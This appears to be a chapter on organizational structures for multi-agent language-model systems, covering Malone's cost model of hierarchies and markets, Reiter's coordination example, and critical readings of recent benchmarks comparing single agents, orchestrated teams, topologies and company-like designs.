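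To derive the production costs, let each agent receive λ tasks a day on average. Let *a* be the daily cost of enough capacity to do one task a day, and *w* the cost of leaving one task unfinished for a day. An agent that works for only one report and has capacity μ will have λ/(μ − λ) unfinished tasks on average, a standard result for a single queue. Its daily cost is

aμ + wλ/(μ − λ).

This is lowest when μ = λ + √(λw/a). For m agents, the total is then

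2m√(λaw) + mλa.

In a large shared pool, some agent is nearly always free, so tasks hardly ever wait. Each agent then has λ/μ unfinished tasks on average, namely those it is working on. The best capacity falls to √(λw/a), and the total cost to

2m√(λaw).

Sharing therefore saves mλa. Tasks take equally long either way, but agents that can't help one another need more capacity to keep up. The second formula is exact only for very large pools, and it applies only when the cost of delay is high enough (w > λa) that the agents have some spare capacity.

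The other two costs can be found by counting. In the table, m is the number of statistics agents and n the number of reports. The failure rates are p_a for a statistics agent, p_r for a report's manager or buyer, p_f for the department manager or broker, and p_e for the executive office. Reassigning a failed agent's work costs r, stopping one report costs s, and stopping all reports costs S.

| Structure | Links | Messages per task | Expected cost of failures |
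|---|---|---|---|
| Product hierarchy | m | 2 | m·p_a·s + n·p_r·s |
| Functional hierarchy | m + 1 | 4 | m·p_a·r + p_f·S + p_e·S |
| Centralized market | m + n | 4 | m·p_a·r + n·p_r·s + p_f·S |
| Decentralized market | m·n | 2m + 2 | m·p_a·r + n·p_r·s |

In the product hierarchy, the manager sends the task and receives the result, which makes two messages. A department manager or broker in the middle doubles that to four. In the decentralized market, each task takes m requests, m bids, an award and a report.

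The product hierarchy therefore has the highest production costs, while the other three tie. It has the lowest coordination costs, followed by the functional hierarchy, the centralized market and the decentralized market. The decentralized market loses least from failures, because it can reassign tasks and no single failure stops everything. Malone ranks the centralized market next, then the functional hierarchy. With the expressions above, this order holds if the executive office's failures cost more than those of all the separate buyers combined.

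The product hierarchy's rank for vulnerability is not fixed. A failure in one division leaves the others running, which management writers often praised. But Malone points out that a single failed agent can stop its whole division, whereas a functional department would give the task to someone else.

Malone also tried other assumptions. If buyers in the decentralized market ask only two agents for bids, each task takes six messages, and this market still has the highest coordination cost. If links are free, the functional hierarchy and the centralized market have the same coordination cost. If each manager has a fixed cost regardless of the number of messages, the model can no longer rank some of the structures.

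### A worked example

Suppose each of the ten reports produces one statistics task a day, capacity for one task a day costs 1, an unfinished task costs 4 a day, and a link costs 0.1 a day. By the formulas above, production costs 50 a day with separate agents and about 40 with shared ones (about 40.1 for a pool of only ten).

Reassigning a failed agent's work costs 1, stopping one report costs 20, and stopping all ten costs 200. All agents and managers fail equally often, except the executive office, which has more to decide and fails three times as often. The table shows the total daily cost, first as messages become cheaper and then as failures become more frequent.

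| Structure | Message costs 1, failure every 1,000 days | Message costs 0.05, failure every 1,000 days | Message costs 0.05, failure every 50 days | Message costs 0.05, failure every 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product hierarchy | **71.4** | 52.4 | 60.0 | 132.0 |
| Functional hierarchy | 81.9 | **43.9** | 59.3 | 205.1 |
| Centralized market | 82.4 | 44.4 | **52.2** | 126.0 |
| Decentralized market | 270.2 | 61.2 | 65.2 | **103.0** |

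When messages are expensive, the ministry should give each report its own statistics agent, although this requires more capacity. Once a message costs less than about 0.47, pooling the agents in one department is cheaper. Relying on an executive office becomes more expensive as failures increase, and the broker's market becomes cheaper than the functional hierarchy when failures come more often than about once in 444 days. The decentralized market is cheapest when they come more often than about once in 12 days, because its 220 messages a day then cost less than the stoppages that a failing broker would cause.

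The two conditions interact. If a message still cost 1, the product hierarchy would remain the cheapest of the four even with a failure every five days, because the decentralized market's messages alone would cost 220 a day.

Growth alone can also change which structure is cheapest overall. With twenty reports and twenty agents, the functional hierarchy's messages would double from 40 to 80 a day, while the decentralized market's would rise from 220 to 840. Malone found that growth doesn't change how the structures rank on each cost, but it raises some costs much faster than others.

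### What the ranking proves

None of the four structures is lowest on all three costs. For any structure, giving enough weight to a cost on which another does better makes that other structure better overall, so no structure is best for every set of weights. A structure that comes second on every cost might not be best for any set of weights, but in the example each of the four is best for some.

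This is a stronger argument than the surveys' agreement, because it rests on stated assumptions and a designer can measure message costs and failure rates in advance. It shows how differences between domains could require different structures, but not that domains differ enough for this to matter. The ministry's ten reports also stayed the same throughout the example, so the best structure for one domain may change from one year to the next as message costs fall.

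The result also depends on which structures are compared. Malone's definitions allow two more, which he leaves out of the main analysis because they are rare among people. One, the fully centralized hierarchy, has a single manager making all the decisions, much like Fox's simple hierarchy. Its agents are shared, so production costs are as low as in a market, and each task needs only two messages, so coordination costs are as low as in a product hierarchy. In the example, its totals are 61.6, 42.6, 54.2 and 164.0. They are lower than those of all four main structures in the first two cases, and higher than a market's only once failures are fairly common.

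Malone suggests that companies rarely use this form because no executive can make that many decisions, and that it might become more common if technology let one manager handle more of them. An AI orchestrator that assigns every task itself has this form, so whether to use one depends heavily on how much a single agent can take in.

Malone tested the model against the history of American business. From about 1850 to 1910, functional hierarchies replaced many small firms that had traded through markets. Railroads had made the markets larger, and coordination costs grow fastest with size in a decentralized market. Between 1950 and 1970, the share of functional hierarchies in a sample of firms fell from about 60 to about 10 percent, while the share of product hierarchies rose from about 20 to about 75 percent. Malone attributes this shift to production becoming much more efficient while coordination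 did not. The share of workers who handle information rose from about a quarter in 1920 to almost half in 1960, which made structures with lower coordination costs more attractive.

The model fits this history, but Malone knew the history when he explained it, so the objection to judging fit after the fact applies here as well. Alfred Chandler and Oliver Williamson explained the same changes by economies of scale and overloaded executives. Malone's forecast is a better test. He predicted that computers would make coordination cheaper, so companies would return to functional hierarchies or decentralized markets, as the ministry does between the first two columns of the table.

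Niman (1992), in a note also titled *Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*, objected to Malone's measure of vulnerability, which counts the losses from parts that break down. Niman argued that a structure also has an opportunity cost if it restricts adjustment to new market conditions, and that the structure with the lowest such cost is the least vulnerable.

In the example, suppose five of the ten reports suddenly need two statistics tasks a day and the other five need none. The shared pool is unaffected because ten tasks still arrive each day. In the product hierarchy, five agents have nothing to do while tasks pile up with the other five, and production costs rise from 50 to 70 a day. Malone's measure records no loss because nothing has failed. Yet in the first column, the extra 20 would make the product hierarchy more expensive than the functional one.

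### A market that cannot coordinate

All of Malone's structures eventually get the work done, but at different costs. Reiter's *Coordination of Economic Activity* (1999) constructs a case in which a market cannot guarantee efficient production at any cost, although a direct exchange of messages can. The participants follow the market's rules faithfully, so selfishness does not cause the failure.

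A manufacturer assembles heavy and light tractors, and each type needs its own kind of gear train from a supplier. The manufacturer can build one tractor every half-week, and the supplier can make one gear train every half-week. A customer orders two tractors a week, which may be two heavy ones, two light ones or one of each. Storage costs money, so the supplier should make each gear train just before the manufacturer needs it.

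If the two managers can talk to each other, this is easy. The manufacturer chooses an order of production and sends it to the supplier as four one-digit numbers.

In a competitive market, the managers see only prices. Suppose the customer wants one tractor of each type and doesn't care which comes first, and prices have to lead both managers to start with the heavy one. Let heavy gear trains cost p₁ in the first half-week and p₂ in the second, and light ones q₁ and q₂. The supplier will make a heavy one first and a light one second only if

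p₁ ≥ q₁ and q₂ ≥ p₂.

The manufacturer earns the same from the customer in either order, so it will start with the heavy tractor only if that order of gear trains is no more expensive than the reverse:

p₁ + q₂ ≤ q₁ + p₂.

The supplier's two conditions add up to p₁ + q₂ ≥ q₁ + p₂. All three can hold only if p₁ = q₁ and p₂ = q₂, so in each half-week the two types of gear train must have the same price. The supplier then earns the same whichever type it makes first. It may start with a light gear train while the manufacturer waits for a heavy one, and neither can tell from the prices which order the other has chosen.

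Reiter then changed the example so that the customer cares when each tractor arrives. Suppose a heavy tractor sells for 8 in the first half-week and 4 in the second, and a light one for 5 and then 6. Heavy gear trains cost 3 and then 2, and light ones 1 and then 3. The supplier earns most by making a heavy gear train first and a light one second. The manufacturer's margin is 5 on a heavy tractor and 4 on a light one in the first half-week, then 2 and 3 in the second, so it chooses the same sequence. The market now works, but Reiter finds that it requires more computation than direct messages, because each manager has to work out the most profitable plan. With direct messages, the supplier only has to follow the instructions it receives.

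Stored gear trains would prevent this failure, as would a standing rule to start with the heavy type whenever profits tie. Such a rule is a norm like those of agent societies, so a market that used it would be relying on a second form of organization. The two cases differ only in whether a customer distinguishes one half of the week from the other. An experimenter comparing structures could easily treat that as a detail of the setup, and would then mistake a real difference between domains for an unstable result.

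Reiter's managers are honest and obedient. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) instead models division managers who know their local conditions and may distort their reports in their own interest. As coordination becomes more important, these managers communicate better with one another and worse with headquarters. Leaving decisions to the divisions can therefore be better than centralizing them, even when coordination matters a great deal.

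### Do these models apply to software agents?

Malone thought that part of the theory should hold for people and computers alike, since both have to assign tasks and exchange messages. The calculations for queues and messages don't assume that the workers are human. Malone and Smith (1984), in *Tradeoffs in Designing Organizations*, had already applied an early version to task scheduling in computer networks. In *Modeling the Performance of Organizational Structures* (1988), they found the same rankings consistent with how computer systems had evolved.

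Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, agree that designers of AI agents should learn from organization science, but only where its principles suit machines. Companies motivate people with contracts, visible work and a balance of risk and reward, whereas an agent's incentives come from a reward function its designers specify. Language models also imitate human behavior without having lived a human life. Xian and colleagues add that standard theories of organization design don't account for agents that don't keep to their assigned roles over a long exchange, or for doubts about whether performance tests measure the right thing.

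They call a principle constructive if a system that follows it scores higher, on average over a set of tasks, than the same system under a baseline principle. They do not report an experiment that applies this definition. An average can also hide the fact that the better principle changes from task to task. A principle that raises the score by 10 points on half the tasks and lowers it by 8 on the other half would count as constructive, although a designer would do better to use it only on the first half.

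Some findings about companies may not apply to software agents. Volberda, van der Weerdt and colleagues found that a firm's performance depends on contingency fit and also on institutional fit, which is how well the firm matches the norms and expectations around it. A group of agents inside one program has few such expectations to meet, so a structure that helps companies partly by meeting them may not help the agents.

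Malone's assumptions also need checking for language models. In his model, idle capacity costs as much as busy capacity, so sharing agents reduces production cost. An agent that rents a language model by the token costs almost nothing while it waits. If idle capacity were free, all four structures would have the same production cost, and the product hierarchy would be the cheapest in the first three columns of the example.

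His assumption that agents fail independently is doubtful too. Ten statistics agents that run on the same language model may all misread the same table, and then passing the task to another agent doesn't help. The decentralized market's advantage over the product hierarchy comes entirely from reassigning tasks, so it would disappear for errors of this kind.

The model also assumes that someone notices a failure. A crashed program is easy to notice, but a language model that makes a mistake usually returns a fluent report that looks finished. A manager who doesn't check the report will pass the mistake on, so the expected cost of failures should include both the checking and the errors that get through. Designers could still use Malone's method with these corrections, but they would first have to measure how often their agents fail, how often they fail together, and how many decisions one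 orchestrator can make before its judgment gets worse.

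## How the best structure depends on the task: tests on language-model agents

Researchers have also compared structures more directly than Malone did, by running the same language models in several structures on the same tasks. Their results let us check whether the ranking of structures reverses between domains, and whether anything we can measure in advance predicts when it will.

### Five structures on six kinds of task

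Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five structures:

- Single agent: one agent does everything, in up to ten steps.
- Independent: three agents attempt the task without any contact, and an aggregator joins their answers end to end without comparing them.
- Centralized: an orchestrator divides the task among three agents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds.
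- Decentralized: three agents, each able to message the other two, debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange a limited number of messages.

The centralized group is a hierarchy with one manager, the decentralized group is a fully connected team, and the hybrid is a hierarchy with direct links between its branches.

The experiment used nine models: GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 from OpenAI; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google; and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic. All nine now have successors. The experiment tested each structure with each model on four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, so two further benchmarks used only the other eight models, for a total of 260 configurations.

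The table shows the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark, and how far the best and worst groups were above or below it, as a percentage of the single agent's rate. On Finance Agent, for example, the centralized group succeeded on 63.1 percent of tasks and the single agent on 34.9 percent, a gain of 28 percentage points, or 80.8 percent.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
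|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 50 questions for junior financial analysts | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100 questions that need facts from several websites | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench | 100 office jobs, such as managing email and calendars | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | 20 jobs done by typing commands to a computer | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
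| SWE-bench Verified | 20 reported problems in real software projects | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | 100 objects to craft in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

No structure came first on every benchmark. The single agent won on two, the decentralized group on two, and the centralized and independent groups on one each. Some of these wins mean little. The Terminal-Bench averages cover nine models because they include Gemini 3 Flash, and the independent group led there by only one success in 180 attempts.

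Averaged over the four groups and six benchmarks, a group scored 0.3 percent below the single agent. This average depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Without PlanCraft, groups would average about 10 percent above the single agent, and without Finance Agent, about 15 percent below it. Kim and colleagues give an interval of −58.7 to +77.2 percent for the average, which reflects how widely the individual results vary.

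The gap between Finance Agent and PlanCraft is far too large to be chance. Of the ten pairs of structures, seven rank in opposite order on the two benchmarks. Kim and colleagues report that rankings stayed stable across domains, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but this doesn't fit their averages. The biggest reversals involve the single agent, which came last on finance and first on crafting. The three groups whose agents communicated scored close together on finance, at 60.4 to 63.1 percent, and somewhat further apart on crafting, at 28.2 to 34.6 percent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the task determines whether one agent or several works better than that it determines which of two ways of organizing several works better.

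Kim and colleagues gave every structure the same tools and task prompts, and matched the reasoning budget at an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. But the budgets were probably not matched that closely. Their settings allow a single agent 10 steps and a centralized group up to 45 (three agents, three steps each, five rounds). On average, the single agent took 7.2 turns and the centralized group took 27.7. The two had almost the same overall success rate, but the centralized group had only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. Because the groups probably used more tokens, the results where they did worse than the single agent are more convincing, and the results where they did better are less convincing.

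### Why finance gained and crafting lost

Kim and colleagues read the agents' transcripts to explain the two extremes. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The centralized group divided the same task among three agents. One researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and the third did the crafting. Looking up a recipe takes one step, and every agent could see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. The group spent much of its budget on messages, although the task required almost no communication.

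In the finance example, a single agent investigating a merger searched the news, looked briefly at company filings, and then followed one lead after another without researching broadly enough. In the centralized group, one agent researched news and regulation, another examined the filings, and a third assessed the effect on the companies' operations. The orchestrator combined their findings. These parts don't depend on one another, whereas each step in crafting depends on the state left by the previous step.

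The independent groups' scores only partly fit this account. Their agents exchanged no messages, yet they did worst on PlanCraft, so messages can't be the only reason groups failed there. Each agent may have had too few steps to finish, and joining three crafting plans end to end doesn't make one good plan. On Finance Agent, the independent groups gained 57 percent without any coordination, which is about 20 points, compared with 28 for the centralized group. Most of the benefit seems to have come from three agents looking at more material, and the orchestrator added about 8 points.

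Kim and colleagues attribute the orchestrator's contribution to checking. They estimate from the transcripts that errors multiplied 17.2-fold in independent groups and 4.4-fold in centralized ones. These factors measure the extra work that errors caused. Failure rates across all benchmarks differed much less, at 53.4 percent of tasks for single agents, 53.7 percent for centralized groups and 63.0 percent for independent groups.

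### A rule for choosing the structure

To predict which structure would do best, Kim and colleagues fitted an equation with 20 parameters to the 260 results. It estimates a success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and five measures of coordination, such as messages per turn. They tested it by cross-validation, fitting the equation to four-fifths of the results, predicting the remaining fifth and repeating this until they had predicted every result.

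The full equation's predictions had an R², the share of the variation in the results that an equation accounts for, of 0.373. An equation with only capability, tools and number of agents reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination and everything else added 0.013. The standard deviation of R² across the five rounds was 0.170, more than ten times this gain. Kim and colleagues also report a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, and the full equation ranks last on it among the four they tried.

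The equation did much better at choosing a structure. It picked the best one for 87 percent of held-out configurations, against 20 percent for random guessing and 54 percent for a model that used only capability. But the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks used to fit the equation. For example, when it predicted how GPT-5 would do on PlanCraft, it had already been fitted to other models' failures there. Each benchmark also has a different number of tools (2, 3, 4, 5, 7 or 16), so the tool count alone identifies the benchmark. Kim and colleagues don't compare the equation with the rule "choose whatever worked for the other models on this benchmark", which would be a fairer test.

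They did try leaving out one whole benchmark at a time. The equation then predicted success rates poorly, and they don't report how often it still picked the right structure. They also tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which now have successors too. The equation recommended the hybrid for all three, with a predicted success rate of 56 percent. The hybrid scored 39, 44 and 40 percent, and a centralized or decentralized group did better each time. With GPT-5.2, the single agent also did better than the hybrid, scoring 45 percent.

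A simpler rule from the same analysis is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. The rule rests on the benefit of extra agents shrinking as the single agent's score rises. This effect has a p-value (the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance) of 0.004 if all 260 results are treated as independent, but 0.105 once the analysis accounts for similarities between results from the same benchmark. Groups also score higher where the single agent scores higher, and that effect survives the correction, but it is no reason to add agents or leave them out.

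The averages in the table don't follow the rule closely either. Terminal-Bench is below the limit, but three of the four groups did worse than the single agent there. Workbench is above the limit, but the decentralized group did slightly better than the single agent.

Kim and colleagues check the rule on 16 combinations of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, and find that 94 percent fit. One can reproduce this figure, 15 of 16, by counting a case below the limit as a fit whenever any of the four groups beat the single agent. With 20 tasks per score, the best of four groups would often beat the single agent by luck even if all were equally good, so the nine cases below the limit are weak evidence. The seven at or above it are stronger evidence, because they fit only if the single agent did at least as well as all four groups, which it did in six.

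### Complexity and decomposability

Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1 and concluded that groups help below about 0.40 and hurt above it. But Finance Agent, where groups gained most, scores 0.407, and PlanCraft, where they lost most, scores 0.419. Both scores are above the threshold and too close to separate the two benchmarks, even though the score is partly based on how much performance fell on each benchmark under multi-agent coordination.

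They conclude that decomposability, how far a task splits into parts that agents can do independently, matters more than complexity. This agrees with the transcripts and with the long-standing view that hierarchies suit divisible tasks. But they didn't measure decomposability. The equation has no term for it, and they describe Finance Agent as decomposable and PlanCraft as sequential after seeing the results. Contingency theorists had the same difficulty with "fit". A stronger test would have someone rate the decomposability of new benchmarks before any agent attempts them.

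### How much of the work agents can share

Researchers can avoid this problem by building the tasks themselves, so they know in advance how much of the work can be divided. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this with programming tasks in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* and compared the results with Amdahl's law, a limit from parallel computing.

Suppose a job takes one agent a total time of 1, and a share p of it can run in parallel. With n agents, the parallel share takes at least p/n, and the rest takes 1 − p as before. The job can therefore speed up by at most a factor of

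1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If the transport ministry's report takes one agent ten hours, nine for searches that agents can divide among themselves and one for writing, then five agents need at least 1 + 9/5 = 2.8 hours, which makes them at most 3.6 times as fast. If only five of the ten hours can be divided, five agents need at least 5 + 5/5 = 6 hours and are at most 1.7 times as fast, and a hundred agents would still need at least 5.05 hours.

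Each of the experimental tasks had twenty subtasks with their own tests. The tasks were to write a library of mathematical functions, analyze data and draw an image in code. Each came in three versions:

| Version | Structure of the 20 subtasks | p | Limit with 5 agents | Limit with any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 18 independent | 0.9 | 3.57 | 10 |
| Mixed | 10 independent, 10 in a chain | 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 |
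| Serial | 16 dependent on one another | 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

Teams of one to five copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2) attempted each version five times. In the first experiment, the researchers assigned every subtask to an agent beforehand. The speed-ups followed the predicted order, largest on the parallel version and almost absent on the serial one. On the parallel version, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell clearly short of the limit, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not significantly below it.

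This is close to the evidence needed to support the domain explanation, since a property known in advance predicted how much a team would gain. It is less useful for choosing a kind of team. In a second experiment, the agents claimed subtasks themselves and messaged one another to divide the work. The median speed-up was 1.36 with fixed assignments and 0.88 with self-assignment, so a typical self-assigned team was slower than one agent. Amdahl's limit is never below 1, and the formula therefore leaves out whatever caused this slowdown.

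Mieczkowski and colleagues attribute the difference between self-assigned and fixed-assignment teams to coordination problems. Self-assigned agents edited the same file at the same time and overwrote each other's work, rewrote files that a teammate had finished, or started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without completing anything. Their median run had 19 failed tests, compared with 4 when assignments were fixed.

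One disadvantage of fixed assignments was that the whole team had to wait for a slow agent. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 2.64 seconds with fixed assignments and 1.42 seconds with self-assignment, where faster agents could pick up unfinished work. Fixed assignments were still faster with each of the three models.

The researchers call the fixed teams centralized, but no agent in them acted as manager. The researchers divided the work beforehand, knowing exactly which subtasks depended on which. An orchestrator would have to work out the dependencies itself, which takes time and may go wrong. The experiment therefore shows the value of a good plan that the agents did not have to make, and a real hierarchy would have a smaller advantage.

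On the serial tasks, teams with fixed assignments used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent on average and were 1.13 times as fast. In self-assigned teams, token use rose with the number of agents, but speed did not.

### Local and global problems

Some problems can't be divided into separate pieces at all, because the answer is an agreement among the agents. How many of the others an agent must hear from then matters more than how much work runs in parallel. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, gave groups of 4 to 100 agents five such problems:

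- Coloring: each agent picks a color that differs from its neighbors' colors.
- Matching: agents form pairs with their neighbors.
- Vertex cover: the group selects as few agents as possible so that every link has a selected agent on at least one end.
- Leader election: exactly one agent becomes leader.
- Consensus: all agents settle on the same value.

The researchers kept the model and instructions the same and varied the topology, the graph of which agents could message which others. They tested three sparse networks: small-world, in which most links are local and a few are long; scale-free, in which a few agents have many links; and Delaunay, in which agents link to others located nearby. They also tested a chain, a hierarchy and a fully connected group.

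Most topologies did well on coloring. With 100 agents, the small-world network, the scale-free network and the hierarchy all succeeded 97 or 98 percent of the time. Each agent only has to avoid its neighbors' colors, so distant agents' choices matter little. On matching with 50 agents, the hierarchy succeeded 80 percent of the time, the scale-free network 68 percent and the fully connected group only 24 percent. On consensus the order reversed, and only the fully connected group succeeded consistently.

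Full connection also used fewer tokens overall, because it needed far fewer rounds, even though each round uses more tokens when every agent receives messages from every other. With 100 agents, the fully connected group reached consensus in 3 rounds and used 2.6 million tokens, while the small-world network used 10.7 million over 15 rounds and failed to reach consensus.

Orogat and colleagues conclude that designers should match the topology to the information a task needs, and their results fit the idea that the domain determines the best structure. But agents can still reach consensus in a sparse network. The researchers allowed up to 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the number of links between the two agents that are farthest apart, so that information could cross the network. If every agent passed on the smallest value it had heard so far and adopted that value at the end, they would all hold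 the same value after D rounds, whatever the network's shape. The agents failed because they didn't find such a rule or didn't keep to it.

A standing rule of this kind is a norm, like the traffic laws for robots on a grid. With it, the sparse networks should reach consensus too, and full connection would lose its main advantage. Designers can decide how agents relay what they hear, but in this experiment the agents improvised, and the ranking of topologies depended on how they did it. Orogat and colleagues ran each setting only once, but noise is unlikely to explain the difference between success at every size and repeated failure.

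Orogat and colleagues also asked several frameworks for building agent systems "What is 2+2?" and measured the delay. A direct call to the model took about half a second, and most frameworks took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds. Concordia, in which a "game master" interprets every action that an agent takes, took 30.6 seconds. They then wrote a minimal program with the same organization, where agents interact only through a shared environment, and it took 0.52 seconds. Anyone who had tested only Concordia would have blamed the form of organization for a delay that came from one program.

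A reversal can also occur within one system. In *MASkills*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed agents that write and revise reusable instructions for themselves, and ran them in three topologies. The table shows the scores on two kinds of question, both using GPT-4o mini.

| Topology | Combining facts from several documents (HotpotQA) | Combining facts from several long conversations (LoCoMo) |
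|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 72.5 | 22.3 |
| Hierarchical | 71.9 | 22.0 |
| Peer-to-peer | 76.3 | 17.2 |

Yao and colleagues suggest that searching documents benefits from agents exploring separately, while remembering a long conversation needs one consistent record. The point about searching agrees with Kim and colleagues' result on BrowseComp-Plus, where the decentralized group had a small lead. On a third test, GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant, the peer group scored 23.3 percent and the centralized group 11.8 percent. As in the finance and crafting experiments, the explanation was proposed after the scores were known.

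### A company compared with a flat group

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closest to proposing one structure that is best for every task. In *OrgAgent*, they organized agents like a company and found that this structure generally did better than a flat group or a single agent.

The company of agents has three layers. At the top, a chief executive and the heads of technology and operations decide how many agents a question needs and with which skills. In the middle, one agent drafts an answer, another reviews it, and a specialist may help with difficult parts. At the bottom, a chief solutions officer writes the final answer in the form the test requires, and a compliance officer checks the format. In the flat group, the same agents, except the compliance officer, discuss the question as equals for up to three rounds.

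The table gives the average scores on three tests. MuSiQue questions require combining several facts, MuSR questions are about long stories such as murder mysteries, and SQuAD 2.0 questions are about a passage that sometimes doesn't contain the answer.

| Test | Model | Single agent | Flat group | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 51.3 | 50.3 | **69.0** |
| MuSiQue | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 48.4 | **57.6** |
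| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 14.6 | **32.6** |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 62.5 | **64.8** |
| MuSR | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | **69.0** | 59.5 |
| MuSR | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | **37.4** | 34.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 31.3 | 28.8 | **63.4** |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 | 31.1 | **63.1** |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 28.2 | **44.8** |

The company won every comparison on two of the tests. On MuSR it lost to the flat group with two of the three models, and its lead with the third was smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Wang and colleagues also note that its gains are more limited on multiple-choice tests. So the company is not consistently the best structure, even across a fairly narrow range of question-answering tasks.

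The scoring may explain much of this pattern. MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0 use F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer and penalizes extra ones. If the reference is "1912", a ten-word sentence containing that year scores only 18 out of 100. The company has an officer whose last task is to put the answer in the required form, which would raise F1 even if the reasoning were no better. The advantage mostly disappears on MuSR, which counts only whether the answer is correct. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that results are weaker on multiple-choice tests because a fixed set of answers leaves less for coordination to improve.

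Declining to answer accounts for another part of the gain. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, and the correct response to these is to decline. The single agents never declined them, the flat groups declined at most 3 percent of them, and the company with GPT-5 mini declined 23 percent. Even if half of all the questions had been unanswerable, this would explain only about 11 of the 35 points by which the company beat the flat group. It may also matter that one agent in the company writes the final answer alone, since the flat group included a chief solutions officer too, but only as one participant in a discussion.

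The executive titles probably matter less than the procedure the agents follow. Orogat and colleagues told GPT-4o mini that it was a data scientist, a researcher or an engineer and found no improvement on five data-analysis tasks. Giving it an expert's step-by-step procedure raised its score on one of them from about 42 to at least 96. If the same holds here, the company gains from its fixed sequence of drafting, reviewing and formatting, and a designer could give that sequence to a single agent.

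The company used 46 to 79 percent fewer tokens than the flat group in all nine comparisons, which fits the small number of links in a tree. But it also used 4 to 22 times as many tokens as the single agent, which had no chance to use that many to try again or check its work. Wang and colleagues could separate these effects by giving the single agent an equal token budget and putting all three systems' answers through the same formatting step before scoring.

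## How the best structure depends on the agents: models, prompts and response to authority

Kim and colleagues averaged each structure's scores over eight or nine models, which hides any differences in how vendors' models respond. The tasks alone can't explain a ranking of structures that changes with the model or the wording of the agents' instructions. Designers of early systems wrote the agents themselves, so they decided how each one would respond to a manager, whereas a language model already has habits that affect how it responds in any role.

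### Seven governments on three models

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, modeled seven groups of agents on historical governments. The designs use four message patterns:

- Pipeline: each agent passes its result to the next. The Qin-Han, Soviet and Mongol designs work this way.
- Gated pipeline: a pipeline with reviewing agents, called gates, that approve or reject what reaches them. The Tang design has one gate and the US federal design has five.
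- Cluster: an orchestrator gives work to several agents in parallel, and another step collects the results. The design based on Edo Japan has four such agents.
- Consensus: one agent makes a proposal and others vote on it. The Athenian design has seven voters.

In the Tang design, a planning agent writes a proposal. A reviewer either returns it for revision or sends it to six "ministries", which carry it out in parallel.

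Fei and colleagues tested each design and a single agent on two benchmarks, using MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. PinchBench has 23 short tasks that require tools, such as managing a calendar or drafting an email. ClaweBench has 104 longer, multi-step tasks. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Design | PinchBench, MiniMax | PinchBench, Kimi | PinchBench, Gemini | ClaweBench, MiniMax | ClaweBench, Kimi | ClaweBench, Gemini |
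|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 | 45.0 | 47.3 | 20.0 |
| Qin-Han (pipeline) | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 | **49.8** | 55.0 | **25.4** |
| Soviet (pipeline) | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 | 47.1 | **55.5** | 23.6 |
| Mongol (pipeline) | 59.3 | **67.3** | 46.3 | 46.7 | 51.4 | 23.6 |
| Tang (one gate) | **88.2** | 21.6 | 27.2 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 21.9 |
| US federal (five gates) | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 | 37.9 | 51.5 | 15.7 |
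| Edo (cluster) | 83.7 | 12.3 | **87.7** | 42.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 |
| Athenian (consensus) | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 | 42.5 | 49.8 | 15.9 |

On PinchBench, the Tang design scored highest with MiniMax and lowest of the seven with Gemini. The Edo design came first with Gemini and sixth with Kimi, where the Mongol pipeline led by 37 points. The tasks were the same each time, so they can't explain these reversals by themselves. Fei and colleagues conclude that the best structure depends on both the model and the task.

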